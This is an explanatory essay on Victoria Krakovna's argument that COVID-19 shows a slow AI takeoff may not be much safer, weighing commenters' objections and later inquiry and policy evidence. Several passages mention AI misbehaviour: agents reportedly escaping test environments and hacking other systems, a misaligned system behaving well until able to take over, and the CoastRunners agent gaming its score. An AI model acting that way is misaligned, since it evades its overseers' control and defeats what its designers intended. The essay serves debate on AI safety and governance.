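# Victoria Krakovna's COVID-19 lessons for a slow AI takeoff

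## What did Krakovna argue about the pandemic and a slow AI takeoff?

Victoria Krakovna researches AI safety at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. She trained in statistics and machine learning, according to the institute's profile *Victoria Krakovna*, and joined DeepMind's safety team after her doctorate.

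On 31 May 2020, in the third month of lockdowns across much of Europe and North America, Krakovna posted *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. She labelled the short post, which also appeared on her personal blog, "fairly speculative" and asked for feedback. She thought most of the world's institutions had badly used the time they had to respond to COVID-19, and she considered what this meant for a hope then common among people who worry about advanced AI, that if the technology arrives gradually, society will have time to notice and deal with the dangers.

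### Slow and fast takeoff

Researchers use "takeoff" to mean the transition from limited AI systems to very powerful ones. The main landmark is usually general AI, which can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people or better. In a fast takeoff, the transition is sudden, and the world economy shows little sign of it beforehand. In a slow takeoff, AI advances gradually, so weaker systems have already changed the world a great deal by the time general AI appears.

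Krakovna adopted a numerical test for slow takeoff from *Takeoff speeds* (2018) by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI. A takeoff is slow by this test if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano predicted that this would happen.

An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year (1.19 to the fourth power is roughly 2), and one that doubles in a single year grows 100%. At 3% a year, which is close to the world's usual pace, doubling takes about 23 years. So Christiano was predicting a period of growth about six times faster than normal before the explosive phase began. He also predicted that an eight-year doubling (about 9% a year) would come before a two-year doubling (about 41% a year).

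"Slow" is a slightly misleading word for this, because governments and companies may have only a few years to use whatever advantages a slow takeoff has. Suppose growth starts at 3% and the rate then doubles every year, to 6%, 12%, 24% and 48%. Over those four years output rises to 2.18 times its starting level, and no single year has yet brought a doubling, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. Yet growth has risen from an ordinary rate to nearly 50% a year in only four years. If growth instead stays at 3% for the four years, output rises by less than 13%, and a doubling in the fifth year makes the takeoff fast. Christiano guessed that years, rather than months or decades, would separate AI good enough for 50% growth from AI good enough for 100%.

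Christiano expected gradual change mainly because he thought people can usually build a slightly worse version of a thing first, and a slightly worse version of general AI would already have an enormous effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk and the best-known defender of a fast takeoff, replied that some inventions work only past a threshold. For example, nobody had a somewhat weaker atom bomb in the years before the atom bomb. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, reported that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Krakovna asked how well things would go if the takeoff did turn out to be slow, without trying to settle this debate.

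### Why a slow takeoff looked safer

People usually expected humanity to cope better with a slow takeoff than with a fast one. Alexander explained that if AI improves gradually, people will see that a transformation is under way before the situation becomes desperate. Researchers can study how systems a little below human level behave, win governments' support, and proceed without getting every detail right in advance. In a fast takeoff, most people would still think transformative AI was thirty years away when somebody built it, and the safety work would have to be ready by then, without any trial and error.

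Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group, had made a more detailed case. They defined takeoff a little differently from Christiano, calling it slow if AI took years or decades to go from near human level to far beyond it, and fast if it took months or less. They argued that nobody yet knows what form general AI will take, so specific safety work done now may turn out to be useless. In a slow takeoff, researchers could study the systems they had to make safe, which could make their work several times more valuable. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord put more weight on growing public concern. Once the danger looked imminent, they thought, concern could spread through society until support for safety work matched or exceeded support for work on climate change. The total amount of safety work might then grow to hundreds of times what people had done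 before.

That last step is a forecast of how people and institutions behave when a danger becomes apparent. It is plausible, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord called it "easy to imagine" and did not test it against a real case. Krakovna's comparison addresses that gap.

Krakovna presented her post as an expansion of a point Christiano made in *Takeoff speeds*. In her summary, he held that a slow takeoff was more likely than a fast one but not necessarily easier to manage, because it would bring its own problems, such as large-scale coordination. Alexander described the same difficulty, saying that with many companies and governments involved, there would be many chances to influence events but nobody in a position to steer them. In a fast takeoff, one competent team might, at least in principle, do everything right by itself.

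### The argument, premise by premise

She wrote the argument as a short essay around three headings. Set out as premises, it runs like this:

1. A slow takeoff has three advantages: people can learn from experience with weaker AI, act on warning signs, and agree in good time that there is a serious problem.
2. The COVID-19 pandemic offered the same three opportunities.
3. Most of the world's institutions did not take them.
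4. The risk from general AI is less tangible than the risk of a pandemic, and people understand it less well, so institutions should find it harder to handle.
5. Therefore, unless institutions improve, a good outcome is not what we should expect by default from a slow takeoff.

Much of the argument's strength comes from the fourth premise. Governments already recognised pandemics as a danger, and pandemics have a long history and consequences that anyone can picture. Krakovna reasoned that if institutions fail to handle a pandemic, they seem less likely to handle a less familiar danger. Readers who think AI would be the easier problem in some important respect will reject this step, as several commenters did.

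Under "learning from experience", she compared weaker AI systems with earlier epidemics such as SARS, the coronavirus outbreak of 2002 to 2004, which spread much less widely than COVID-19. She said health authorities learned some useful lessons from those outbreaks but failed to generalize them to a virus with somewhat different properties, including transmission by people without symptoms and "higher virulence". She said general AI may likewise differ from earlier systems in ways that make existing solutions poorly suited to it.

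She clarified this parallel a few weeks later, after Rohin Shah, who edited the *Alignment Newsletter*, summarised the post as a worry about moving from "narrow" AI to general AI. Krakovna objected to the word "narrow" because she had in mind the increasingly general systems that people would meet along the way, not only programs built for a single task. The clarification makes her claim bolder, since lessons from a nearly general system should carry over more easily than lessons from a chess program.

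Krakovna described two kinds of "warning signs." Western countries had at least a month's notice while the virus spread in China, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or build testing capacity. Experts had also warned of a coronavirus outbreak for many years, but most governments did not stockpile medical supplies. She noted that some governments responded much better than others, but she was troubled that so many had passed up cheap precautions.

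Krakovna also drew a parallel about the lack of consensus before the lockdowns. As late as March 2020, people were calling the virus "overblown" and "just like the flu", so anyone who wanted a timely response had to act before there was agreement and risk appearing to overreact. Krakovna saw an "unfortunate irony", familiar to her from debates about AI, in how those who dismiss the danger seem like prudent sceptics while those who want early action seem panicky. She expected people to keep dismissing each new advance as not real AI, even as increasingly capable systems came into use.

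### No fire alarm

Krakovna tied the third parallel to the "no fire alarm" hypothesis from Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which opens with a 1968 psychology experiment. Bibb Latané and John Darley had groups of three students complete a questionnaire in a room that soon began to fill with smoke. Five of the eight groups did not react or report the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. In later variations, a student alone responded 75% of the time, while a student sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time.

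The smoke was the same in each case, so a lack of evidence cannot explain the difference. Yudkowsky thought the students who were with other people were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm solves that problem. It is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, but everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it, so no one feels silly about walking out. Yudkowsky claimed that general AI will have no such alarm. Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, understood him to mean that no development in AI will show the problem so clearly that everyone knows it has become acceptable, "instead of embarrassing", to be alarmed.

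Krakovna thought the hypothesis would hold in a slow takeoff as well as in a fast one, where there is little to see until it is too late. Christiano, by contrast, predicted in *Takeoff speeds* that incredibly powerful AI would emerge in a world where crazy things were already happening and "probably everyone is already freaking out". Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later argued over this passage. The experiment gives Krakovna some support, because the smoke built up gradually and most of the groups still sat there. A slow takeoff would provide more evidence of danger, but more evidence does not by itself remove the fear of being the first to react.

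Her claim about AI goes further than the parallel she drew with the pandemic. Agreement about COVID-19 came late, but within months of the first cases. She wrote that people might still disagree about how much general AI matters right up to the point when somebody builds it, and by then it could be too late to deal with the dangers. She raised this as a possibility, and the pandemic alone could not establish it.

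### Could rapid change produce better institutions?

Krakovna raised one objection to her own conclusion. A slow takeoff would transform much of the world before general AI arrived, and that could include institutions. Perhaps more competent institutions would replace those that could not keep up. How institutions performed in 2020 would then be a poor guide to how well their successors would handle general AI.

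She answered that the old institutions might fail before anyone had built good replacements, leaving the world more chaotic just when it most needed to coordinate. In the comments, she added that powerful but not fully general AI might open a new path to improving institutions, but it was unclear how well that would work, given how hard such reform generally is. She did not try to show that chaos was more likely than improvement, only that nobody could count on improvement.

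Krakovna concluded that a slow takeoff might not be "much safer" than a fast one if institutions have not become more capable before somebody builds general AI. Her argument challenges the assumption that extra time makes a large difference regardless of who is in charge of using it. She did not say that a fast takeoff would be preferable or that the two would be equally dangerous, and a reader could accept all her premises and still think a slow takeoff somewhat safer.

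### How far she changed her mind

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, asked Krakovna in the comments whether COVID-19 had changed her overall assessment of that risk, which the post had not made clear. Dai had been pessimistic before the pandemic and said it had mainly filled in the details of how institutions were likely to fail. Krakovna replied that the response to the virus had been "a minor update" for her and "mildly surprising", given what she already thought of institutional competence.

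Krakovna's update was small, as one would expect from somebody who had not rated institutions highly to begin with. She gave no figures, but an invented example shows why. Suppose somebody is 90% sure that the world's institutions are weak, and thinks weak institutions have a 90% chance of mishandling a pandemic and strong ones a 50% chance. After seeing them mishandle one, that person should be about 94% sure. Somebody who made the same assumptions but started at 50% should move to about 64%. Krakovna's post was therefore most useful to readers who had expected governments to respond well to a slow takeoff, which by her own account she had never counted on very much.

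## Do the records of the pandemic and of AI policy bear out her three claims?

Krakovna wrote in the first months of the pandemic, before any official inquiry had reported. Investigators and epidemiologists have since established much of what governments knew and when, so her statements about COVID-19 can be checked fairly closely. The evidence about AI is thinner, partly because it is unclear whether a takeoff has begun.

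Nobody can yet say whether the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. World output is still growing at roughly its usual pace, and economists could confirm a four-year doubling only afterwards. But some of what Krakovna expected in the run-up to general AI has already happened: increasingly general systems are in wide use, some have caused trouble, and governments have a chance to respond. Their actions in 2025 and 2026 are evidence of how institutions treat early signs, but weaker evidence of how they would cope with an economy that doubles in four years.

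### Learning from experience

Krakovna thought health authorities had learned useful lessons from SARS but failed to apply them to COVID-19. This describes the UK quite well but South Korea and Taiwan poorly.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry first examined how ready the country had been. Its chair, Hallett (2024), concluded in *Module 1 report* that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Planners had concentrated on influenza, which Hallett accepted was the biggest predictable threat, and had largely neglected other diseases. No exercise in any of the UK's four nations had simulated a new infectious disease at pandemic scale, so nobody had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011. The Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024) says that ministers never properly tested it and abandoned it when the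 virus came.

So far this is the failure to generalize that Krakovna described, but British officials had also drawn several of the right lessons from earlier coronaviruses and then not acted on them. In a 2005 review of SARS, the Health Protection Agency noted that contact tracing and isolation had controlled outbreaks without a rapid test, a vaccine or an effective treatment. In February 2016, officials held Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. The exercise produced twelve actions, including a plan to scale up testing, a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. Hallett found that the health department never assigned the actions to anyone and completed neither the briefing paper nor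 the work on quarantine.

After MERS, South Korea added spare hospital and isolation beds and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. In January 2020 it quickly began finding and isolating contagious people. Taiwan, which had been through SARS, took only days to trace people who might have been exposed, made them quarantine, and restricted international travel early. Adam Kucharski, an epidemiologist quoted in the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Expert comment first report UK Covid-19 Inquiry published*, said SARS and MERS had also left Singapore, Japan and Hong Kong better prepared than the UK. He thought digital contact tracing had helped Taiwan and South Korea manage with fewer blanket restrictions.

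Lessons from one coronavirus could therefore carry over to another with different properties, at least in places that had felt the earlier threat directly. But five places are a small sample, and most have borders that are unusually easy to control, so experience may not explain the whole difference. Experience can also make governments complacent. Hallett thought the swine flu pandemic of 2009 and 2010, which turned out to be mild, had this effect on British governments, and a run of minor AI accidents might have it too.

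Krakovna was wrong to list "higher virulence" among the properties that set COVID-19 apart from earlier pathogens, since SARS was much deadlier to the people who caught it. Hallett gave fatality rates of about 10% for SARS and 35% for MERS early in their outbreaks, compared with 0.5% to 1% for COVID-19. COVID-19 did more damage because it reached far more people, and people without symptoms often passed it on. SARS killed 774 people out of 8,096 known cases, while COVID-19 caused an estimated 22 million excess deaths (deaths beyond the number expected in normal times). The correction does little harm to her argument and may even help it, since anyone who judged the new virus by its fatality rate would have underestimated the danger.

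Studies of many countries reveal little about SARS in particular, but they can show whether preparation helped in general. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (The Lancet, 2022), Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They used estimates of total infections because official counts miss many cases. They then adjusted for circumstances governments cannot readily change, such as altitude, season, population density and national income, and looked for links between infections and more than two dozen measures of preparedness, health care, government and trust.

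Bollyky and colleagues found that the standard preparedness scores did not predict infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted their government had fewer infections, and the link was stronger for trust in other people. Less corrupt countries also had fewer infections. If the link with trust between people were causal, raising that trust everywhere to at least Denmark's level might have prevented about 40% of the world's infections. But they warned that their design could not establish causes, and about 61% of the variation in infections remained unexplained. They did not test whether a past SARS outbreak helped. Their closest measure was the number of local bat species that host related viruses.

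Other researchers thought this undervalued preparation. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, examined an index that scores countries from 0 to 100 on how well they can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. Well-prepared countries tend to have older populations, and older people are much more likely to die of COVID-19. Across 183 countries, the correlation between a country's score and its excess deaths was slightly positive (0.11) before the researchers adjusted for age and negative (−0.39) afterwards, so better-prepared countries had fewer deaths than their age structure would suggest. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, reported that better-prepared countries also record their infections and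 deaths more completely, which makes them look worse in raw counts.

The 2023 result, however, disappeared when the team used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization or The Economist, and some of the team worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, found a similar link across 59 countries in 2020 and 2021, but it weakened when they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately. The index may partly measure wealth and sound government. In the 2023 study, government effectiveness was the single measure most strongly correlated with low mortality (−0.60). This is consistent with Krakovna's emphasis on competent institutions, but Bollyky and colleagues found no significant link between government effectiveness and infections.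 Preparation probably helped somewhat, but a high score did not guarantee a good outcome. The United States topped the index in 2019 and went on to report more COVID-19 deaths than any other country.

Institutions have had less time to learn from AI, and the European Union has gone furthest in writing rules. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). The rules may already have a gap. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, and some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic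 over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). The legal question is unsettled, but if the lawyers are right, Europe prepared for dangerous products and then met a danger that arose before release, which would be a smaller version of the UK's mistake with influenza. South Korea and Taiwan are evidence on the other side, so the record partly supports Krakovna's claim about learning from experience.

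### Warning signs

Krakovna thought Western governments had at least a month's notice and mostly wasted it. Two inquiries have since singled out the same month, February 2020. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response found in *COVID-19* (2021) that years of warnings had gone unheeded. After the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, too many countries took a "wait and see" approach for a month, when aggressive containment could have forestalled the pandemic. The panel called it "a lost month", according to UN News' *Top COVID probe urges bold overhaul of pandemic prevention measures*. The panel also thought the declaration had come too late, so governments were not responsible for all of the delay.

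The panel argued that the pandemic was preventable, citing the low death tolls in several countries that acted immediately after the declaration, according to Harvard Gazette's *Experts urge global reform before deadlier pandemic emerges* (2021). These countries' responses show that the declaration gave governments enough information to act on, though they don't prove that early action would have worked equally well everywhere.

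The UK Inquiry's second report, *Module 2 Report* (November 2025), covers the same weeks in more detail. In her statement on the report, Hallett also called February 2020 "a lost month". All four UK governments knew that in a reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would catch the virus. It was also clear that the system for testing people and tracing their contacts could not cope with a pandemic. Yet the UK government did not introduce advisory restrictions until 16 March or a compulsory lockdown until 23 March.

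Hallett concluded that England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths in the first wave, a 48% reduction, if the lockdown had come a week earlier. This figure comes from modelling, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025). It covers deaths only up to 1 July 2020, so it doesn't show how many of those people would have died in a later wave. Hallett also thought the compulsory lockdown might have been shorter, or conceivably unnecessary, if the milder restrictions of 16 March had come sooner. She was not recommending lockdowns in general. Her view is close to Krakovna's complaint that governments had passed up easy precautions and faced worse consequences later.

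Krakovna reviewed her own post after the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021. She generally endorsed what she had written and added new government failures. The UK had delayed locking down against the Alpha variant in late 2020 because politicians did not want to "cancel Christmas". Canada and the UK, among others, had imposed travel bans against Omicron when it was already spreading inside their borders. But she believed that governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least when new warning signs resemble earlier ones. She suggested that disasters involving narrow AI might likewise make institutions more responsive.

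The UK Inquiry's findings support Krakovna's claim about the Alpha variant. Hallett found that all four governments pressed on with plans to relax the rules over Christmas while cases grew rapidly, and she called the repetition of earlier failings in late 2020 "inexcusable". Krakovna did not mention the Delta variant, which provides the best evidence of improvement. When it emerged in March 2021, the governments delayed planned relaxations to give the vaccination programme more time, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*.

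Omicron is a less encouraging example than she thought, at least in the UK. Advisers had repeatedly identified a variant that could overcome immunity as the biggest strategic risk, but governments had no detailed contingency plans for one. Although Omicron was milder than earlier variants, more than 30,000 people in the UK died with COVID-19 between November 2021 and June 2022. Hallett thought the consequences would have been disastrous if it had been as severe as its predecessors. Practice did help, but unevenly, and England had gone through three national lockdowns before it responded better to Omicron than it had to Delta. Learning this way requires a society to survive several failures.

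In AI, the disclosures from Anthropic and OpenAI are a warning sign in Krakovna's sense, and governments have noticed. By mid-October 2026, the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Reuters (December 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

The United States has moved more slowly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) described three major proposals in Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures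 would take 18 months to start. That delay is ordinary for a new regulator, but it is more than a third of the four years in Christiano's definition.

These responses go beyond the inaction of February 2020. Europe had legal powers in place before it planned its investigations, whereas the UK had to build mass testing from scratch during the emergency. But investigating a problem does not fix it, and the American proposals are not binding. The record supports Krakovna's claim about warning signs for the pandemic and, so far, partly supports it for AI.

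### Consensus on the problem

Krakovna's third worry was that agreement would come too late. The UK Inquiry's findings complicate this a little, because in 2019 people in the UK and abroad widely agreed, wrongly, that the country was among the best prepared in the world. Hallett found that "groupthink" often undermined the advice ministers received, and that the governments relied partly on misleading assurances about readiness in early 2020. People who agree that a danger exists may also wrongly agree that someone has it under control.

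Officials moved quickly once they grasped how far the virus had spread. By 13 March 2020, it was clear that there were several times more cases than previously estimated, and compulsory restrictions began ten days later. Narrower questions took longer to settle. In her review, Krakovna pointed to the slow acceptance of masks and airborne transmission. She also noted that buildings were still putting great effort into disinfecting surfaces long after there was good reason to think surfaces mattered little.

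Public worry about AI has run well ahead of policy. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, November 2026). This fits poorly with Krakovna's expectation that people would go on seeing the risks as "overblown". But people can tell a pollster they are concerned without having to act on it. The students in Latané and Darley's smoke-filled room experiment might also have admitted to some concern if asked privately.

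Experts have not reached agreement either, even those closest to the technology. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. They already accepted that there was cause for concern and disagreed about what to do.

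Political leaders have been less steady. On 14 September 2026, President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*). By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, November 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*).

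Within about ten weeks, Trump moved from denying the danger to accepting it in some form while rejecting strong rules. Krakovna's comparison to people who called the virus "just like the flu" fits the September remark better than the November ones. By November the dispute was largely over what governments should require of companies, and a poll showing that most people are worried does not settle that. Most of the public already takes the danger seriously, but binding action in the United States has yet to follow. Her claim about consensus remains undecided, since it covers the whole period up to general AI.

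## Is a pandemic a fair model for a slow takeoff?

Governments' mistakes over COVID-19 are relevant to AI only if a slow takeoff would test governments in a similar way. The main critics in the comments under Krakovna's post mostly doubted that it would, and spent less effort defending how governments had behaved. Two of them, Matthew Barnett and Rohin Shah, have since said more about how society is likely to respond to AI.

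### A sudden virus and a gradual technology

Barnett thought the pandemic looked more like a fast takeoff, because the virus appeared suddenly at the start of 2020. In a slow takeoff, AI would already be doing a lot of important work before anything drastic happened.

Barnett therefore expected AI's effects to be as obvious as the effects of cars are to anyone who goes outside. COVID-19 was harder to see. It took months of data to establish that it was worse than seasonal flu, and most people did not see it changing the lives of everyone around them, as cars and computers do. It was also natural and mainly threatened old people, and he thought society treats them as less worthy of concern but denies doing so. If he was right, people had reasons to dismiss the virus that would not apply to AI.

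Ben Pace replied that the world had plenty of notice. Swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had broken out in the previous two decades, and Bill Gates had warned about the next pandemic, yet most Western countries did not take basic precautions. Pace thought COVID-19 would look most like a fast takeoff in a world that had never seen such an outbreak.

Krakovna agreed with Pace but partly conceded Barnett's point. She had started drafting her post about a "medium" takeoff, lasting months, before deciding that a slow one was a better match. She replied that governments' actions in 2020, once the threat was apparent, are most relevant to a medium takeoff, while their preparedness beforehand is most relevant to a slow one.

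This concession undermines her comparison more than she acknowledged. The wasted month of February 2020 fits a medium takeoff, as does nearly everything in her post about late consensus. Only the missing stockpiles and the neglected lessons of SARS still apply to a slow takeoff. Those are substantial failures, and the UK Inquiry has since documented many like them. But Barnett's objection seriously weakens the premise that the pandemic offered the same three opportunities, especially the opportunity to agree in good time.

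Krakovna found his doubts about that parallel reasonable and said she was "not very confident in this analogy overall". She also accepted that AI would probably improve more gradually than epidemics worsen, and saw this as a reason for optimism. But she did not think visible effects would lead people to agree about what would come next. If every home had a general-purpose robot, she wrote, some people would take the risks of general AI more seriously, and others would say that their own robot wasn't trying to take over the world. She expected the share of worried people to grow steadily and a broad consensus to form only late.

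Some later evidence favours Barnett. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Shah described an internal survey at Google DeepMind, where he now leads work on the safety of general AI. It asked researchers what had changed their minds about safety. With about one exception, they named an advance in what AI could do, such as GPT-4. But these were specialists at one company, and they may draw conclusions from a new model that the public would not.

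Barnett returned to the subject in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), which criticised the "assumption of an inattentive humanity" in many stories about AI risk. AI's economic effects were still tiny, but President Joe Biden had just signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had organised an international summit, and leading scientists had signed a statement that mentioned extinction. Barnett quoted Stefan Schubert, who expected people to react more strongly to a serious AI incident than to an oil spill, because AI is new, poorly understood and more powerful every year.

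Schubert's point counts against Krakovna's premise that institutions will find a less familiar danger harder to handle. Unfamiliarity may make people more alarmed, as the polls on AI suggest. But an alarmed government can still act badly, and Barnett worried about that. His example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, an American law against piracy that also banned people from bypassing digital locks even when they were not infringing copyright. He feared hasty AI rules of the same kind more than inaction.

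He also forecast a 60% to 90% chance that the United States would adopt AI safety rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Eight years remain. So far, President Trump has revoked Biden's order, and the main bills in Congress have not become law.

### Familiar causes, more time and prevention

Shah made the most detailed case against the comparison, first in the comments and then more briefly in the Alignment Newsletter. He thought AI would differ from the pandemic in how new the problems were, how long people would have to decide, and whether they could prevent the harm altogether.

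He argued that the pandemic had brought problems nobody had recent experience of. In earlier epidemics, a country that ran short of masks could probably buy them from a country without the disease, but in 2020 that no longer worked. He expected AI alignment to be different because the underlying causes of misalignment would be much the same in weak and powerful systems, even though a powerful system could do far more harm. People could therefore find those causes and work on solutions early.

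The commenter Raemon was astonished that anyone would expect fewer novel problems from AI, which has no precedent, than from a pandemic. Shah replied that he meant the situation about two years before the "point of no return", for example the release of a system that would eventually cause extinction. By then, he thought, researchers would know the causes of misalignment, even if AI was still affecting society in surprising ways.

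Raemon did not think novelty explained the failures of 2020 in any case, and listed some:

- The Food and Drug Administration, the American medicines regulator, hampered efforts to expand testing.
- Hospitals did not start reusing protective equipment when it was clear they would have to within a month.
- Governments waited three weeks to lock down after simple arithmetic showed the need.
- News media played down the risk and put people's worries down to racism.
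- The World Health Organization and the American Centers for Disease Control made misleading statements.

Shah accepted that these were known problems and edited his comment to say that his point "doesn't really explain away our failure with COVID". Krakovna added that anyone who took the likelihood of a respiratory pandemic seriously could have predicted the shortage of protective equipment. When she asked for other novel problems, Shah mentioned food supplies and the difficulty of deciding what a stay-at-home order should cover. Otherwise, he relied on a general sense that there must have been surprises because so much had changed since the last comparable epidemic.

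This objection does little to excuse the record on COVID-19, but its point about AI still stands. If the causes of misalignment become familiar before systems become dangerous, AI will be easier to handle than Krakovna assumed in one important way. Shah's later remarks leave open whether that will happen. He told 80,000 Hours that he expects people to see many of the problems in advance and do something about them. But the success of alignment methods on current systems did not reassure him much, because his original worry was about supervising AI whose arguments or reasoning people cannot follow, and he did not think existing systems had tested that. He also noted that a misaligned system might behave well until it was strong enough to take over, so safety methods would have to keep working past that point.

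Shah observed that most institutions had acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for the virus, but it would be more than fast enough if a slow takeoff allowed several years. However, he also thought that AI might never produce an obvious crisis that forces quick decisions, and that governments might respond to warning signs with measures that do little about existential risk.

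That drawback looks serious given what happened in Britain. Officials had nearly four years after Exercise Alice, the 2016 coronavirus exercise, but left important actions unfinished. In March 2020 the same government closed much of the country within days of deciding it had to. The two months in Shah's argument show how quickly institutions can move in an emergency, but they are a poor guide to how institutions use several quiet years. South Korea did use its years well, so the extra time helps, but only institutions that act without a crisis.

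Shah has since become concerned about a version of this problem. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that if AI starts to speed up AI research, it should speed up safety research in much the same way, because the work is so similar. But he said governance needs different skills, and he doubted that most people in the field would want to use AI to go faster. He had no specific problem in mind that only governments could solve, but he thought it would be shocking if such rapid change did not produce any. According to a summary by the host, Rob Wiblin, Shah still expected the process to take years rather than months. Shah and Krakovna now seem closer on this problem than in 2020, since both doubt that institutions will keep up by default.

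Shah's remaining difference was about prevention. Alignment researchers hope to learn from failures in weaker systems how to stop powerful ones from failing at all. He said he would be "pretty pessimistic" if the plan were to notice a powerful system going wrong and then quickly mobilise institutions against it. On that view, the right comparison is with what governments did before 2020 to guard against an unknown future pandemic. He insisted on judging them by what they knew then, and was not sure cost-effective precautions had been available.

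Krakovna replied that people can prevent pandemics too, by having less contact with wild animals that carry dangerous viruses and by making laboratories more secure. Shah agreed that such measures make pandemics less likely but said that current technology could not eliminate them. His main point was that it was unclear whether civilization had done especially badly at prevention, given what it knew.

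The UK Inquiry's findings partly answer his objection. A plan to expand testing would have been worth having in 2016 even to someone who thought a coronavirus pandemic fairly unlikely, and the unwritten briefing paper on South Korea would have taken almost no effort to write. The findings have less to do with stopping outbreaks at their source, so they don't resolve his doubt about that. The objection also depends on developers stopping to fix the problems they find in weaker systems. If they don't, governments may have to contain a powerful system, which would make the comparison with 2020 much closer.

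### What counts as having met a problem before

Shah's case depends on how far lessons from weaker AI carry over. Another commenter said that people should expect doom by default if they can solve problems only after encountering them. The commenter gave the example of an AI system that values humans and then discovers that the world is fundamentally made of atoms. It is not obvious what the system would value after that, and no narrow system seems to have failed in this way. Shah predicted that the problem would either not arise or show up in systems less general than people, since humans have made the same discovery about atoms.

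He then pointed out that much depends on what counts as "encountering" a problem. His example was CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which researchers trained an AI system to get a high score. The boat could end up circling to collect turbo boosts instead of finishing the race. On the narrowest description, researchers have encountered a fault that one training method, with particular settings, produces on one level of one game. Shah agreed that the outlook is terrible if that is all they can learn from it. On the broadest description, they have encountered the problem that AI systems sometimes fail to benefit people, and anybody who solves that has solved alignment almost by definition. Shah did not know how to take the disagreement further.

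A useful lesson has to fall between the two. One candidate from the boat race is that a system trained on a score may pursue the score at the expense of what its designers wanted. This lesson is general enough to apply to far more capable systems, though it does not provide a remedy.

The same difficulty affects Krakovna's claim that health authorities failed to generalize from SARS. COVID-19 was a new example of a familiar threat, infectious disease. SARS offered a lesson of intermediate generality, that tracing and isolation can control a new coronavirus before there is a vaccine. British officials had drawn that lesson but did not act on it, and more research on weak AI systems would not fix a similar failure to act.

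### Would institutions hold back?

Shah also mentioned an argument that he did not accept. Humanity had kept COVID-19 deaths to a fraction of what they could have been, so anyone reasoning only from that record should expect people to suffer some bad effects of misaligned AI but avert the worst, including extinction. He offered this as a reply to people who simply list civilization's failures and conclude that alignment will fail too. It works against them, but Krakovna had claimed only that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one. Partial success may also help less against a system capable of taking over than against a virus, where every prevented infection helps.

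Raemon expected AI to produce its own kinds of institutional failure. A couple of years before the decisive change, several companies would have similar technology. Some would be cautious, as New Zealand and Singapore had been with the virus, and others would lack the political will to slow down. This comparison may understate the danger of AI, because a careful country could keep its own death toll low while its neighbours did badly, but a company cannot protect its customers from a dangerous system that a rival releases, however careful it is.

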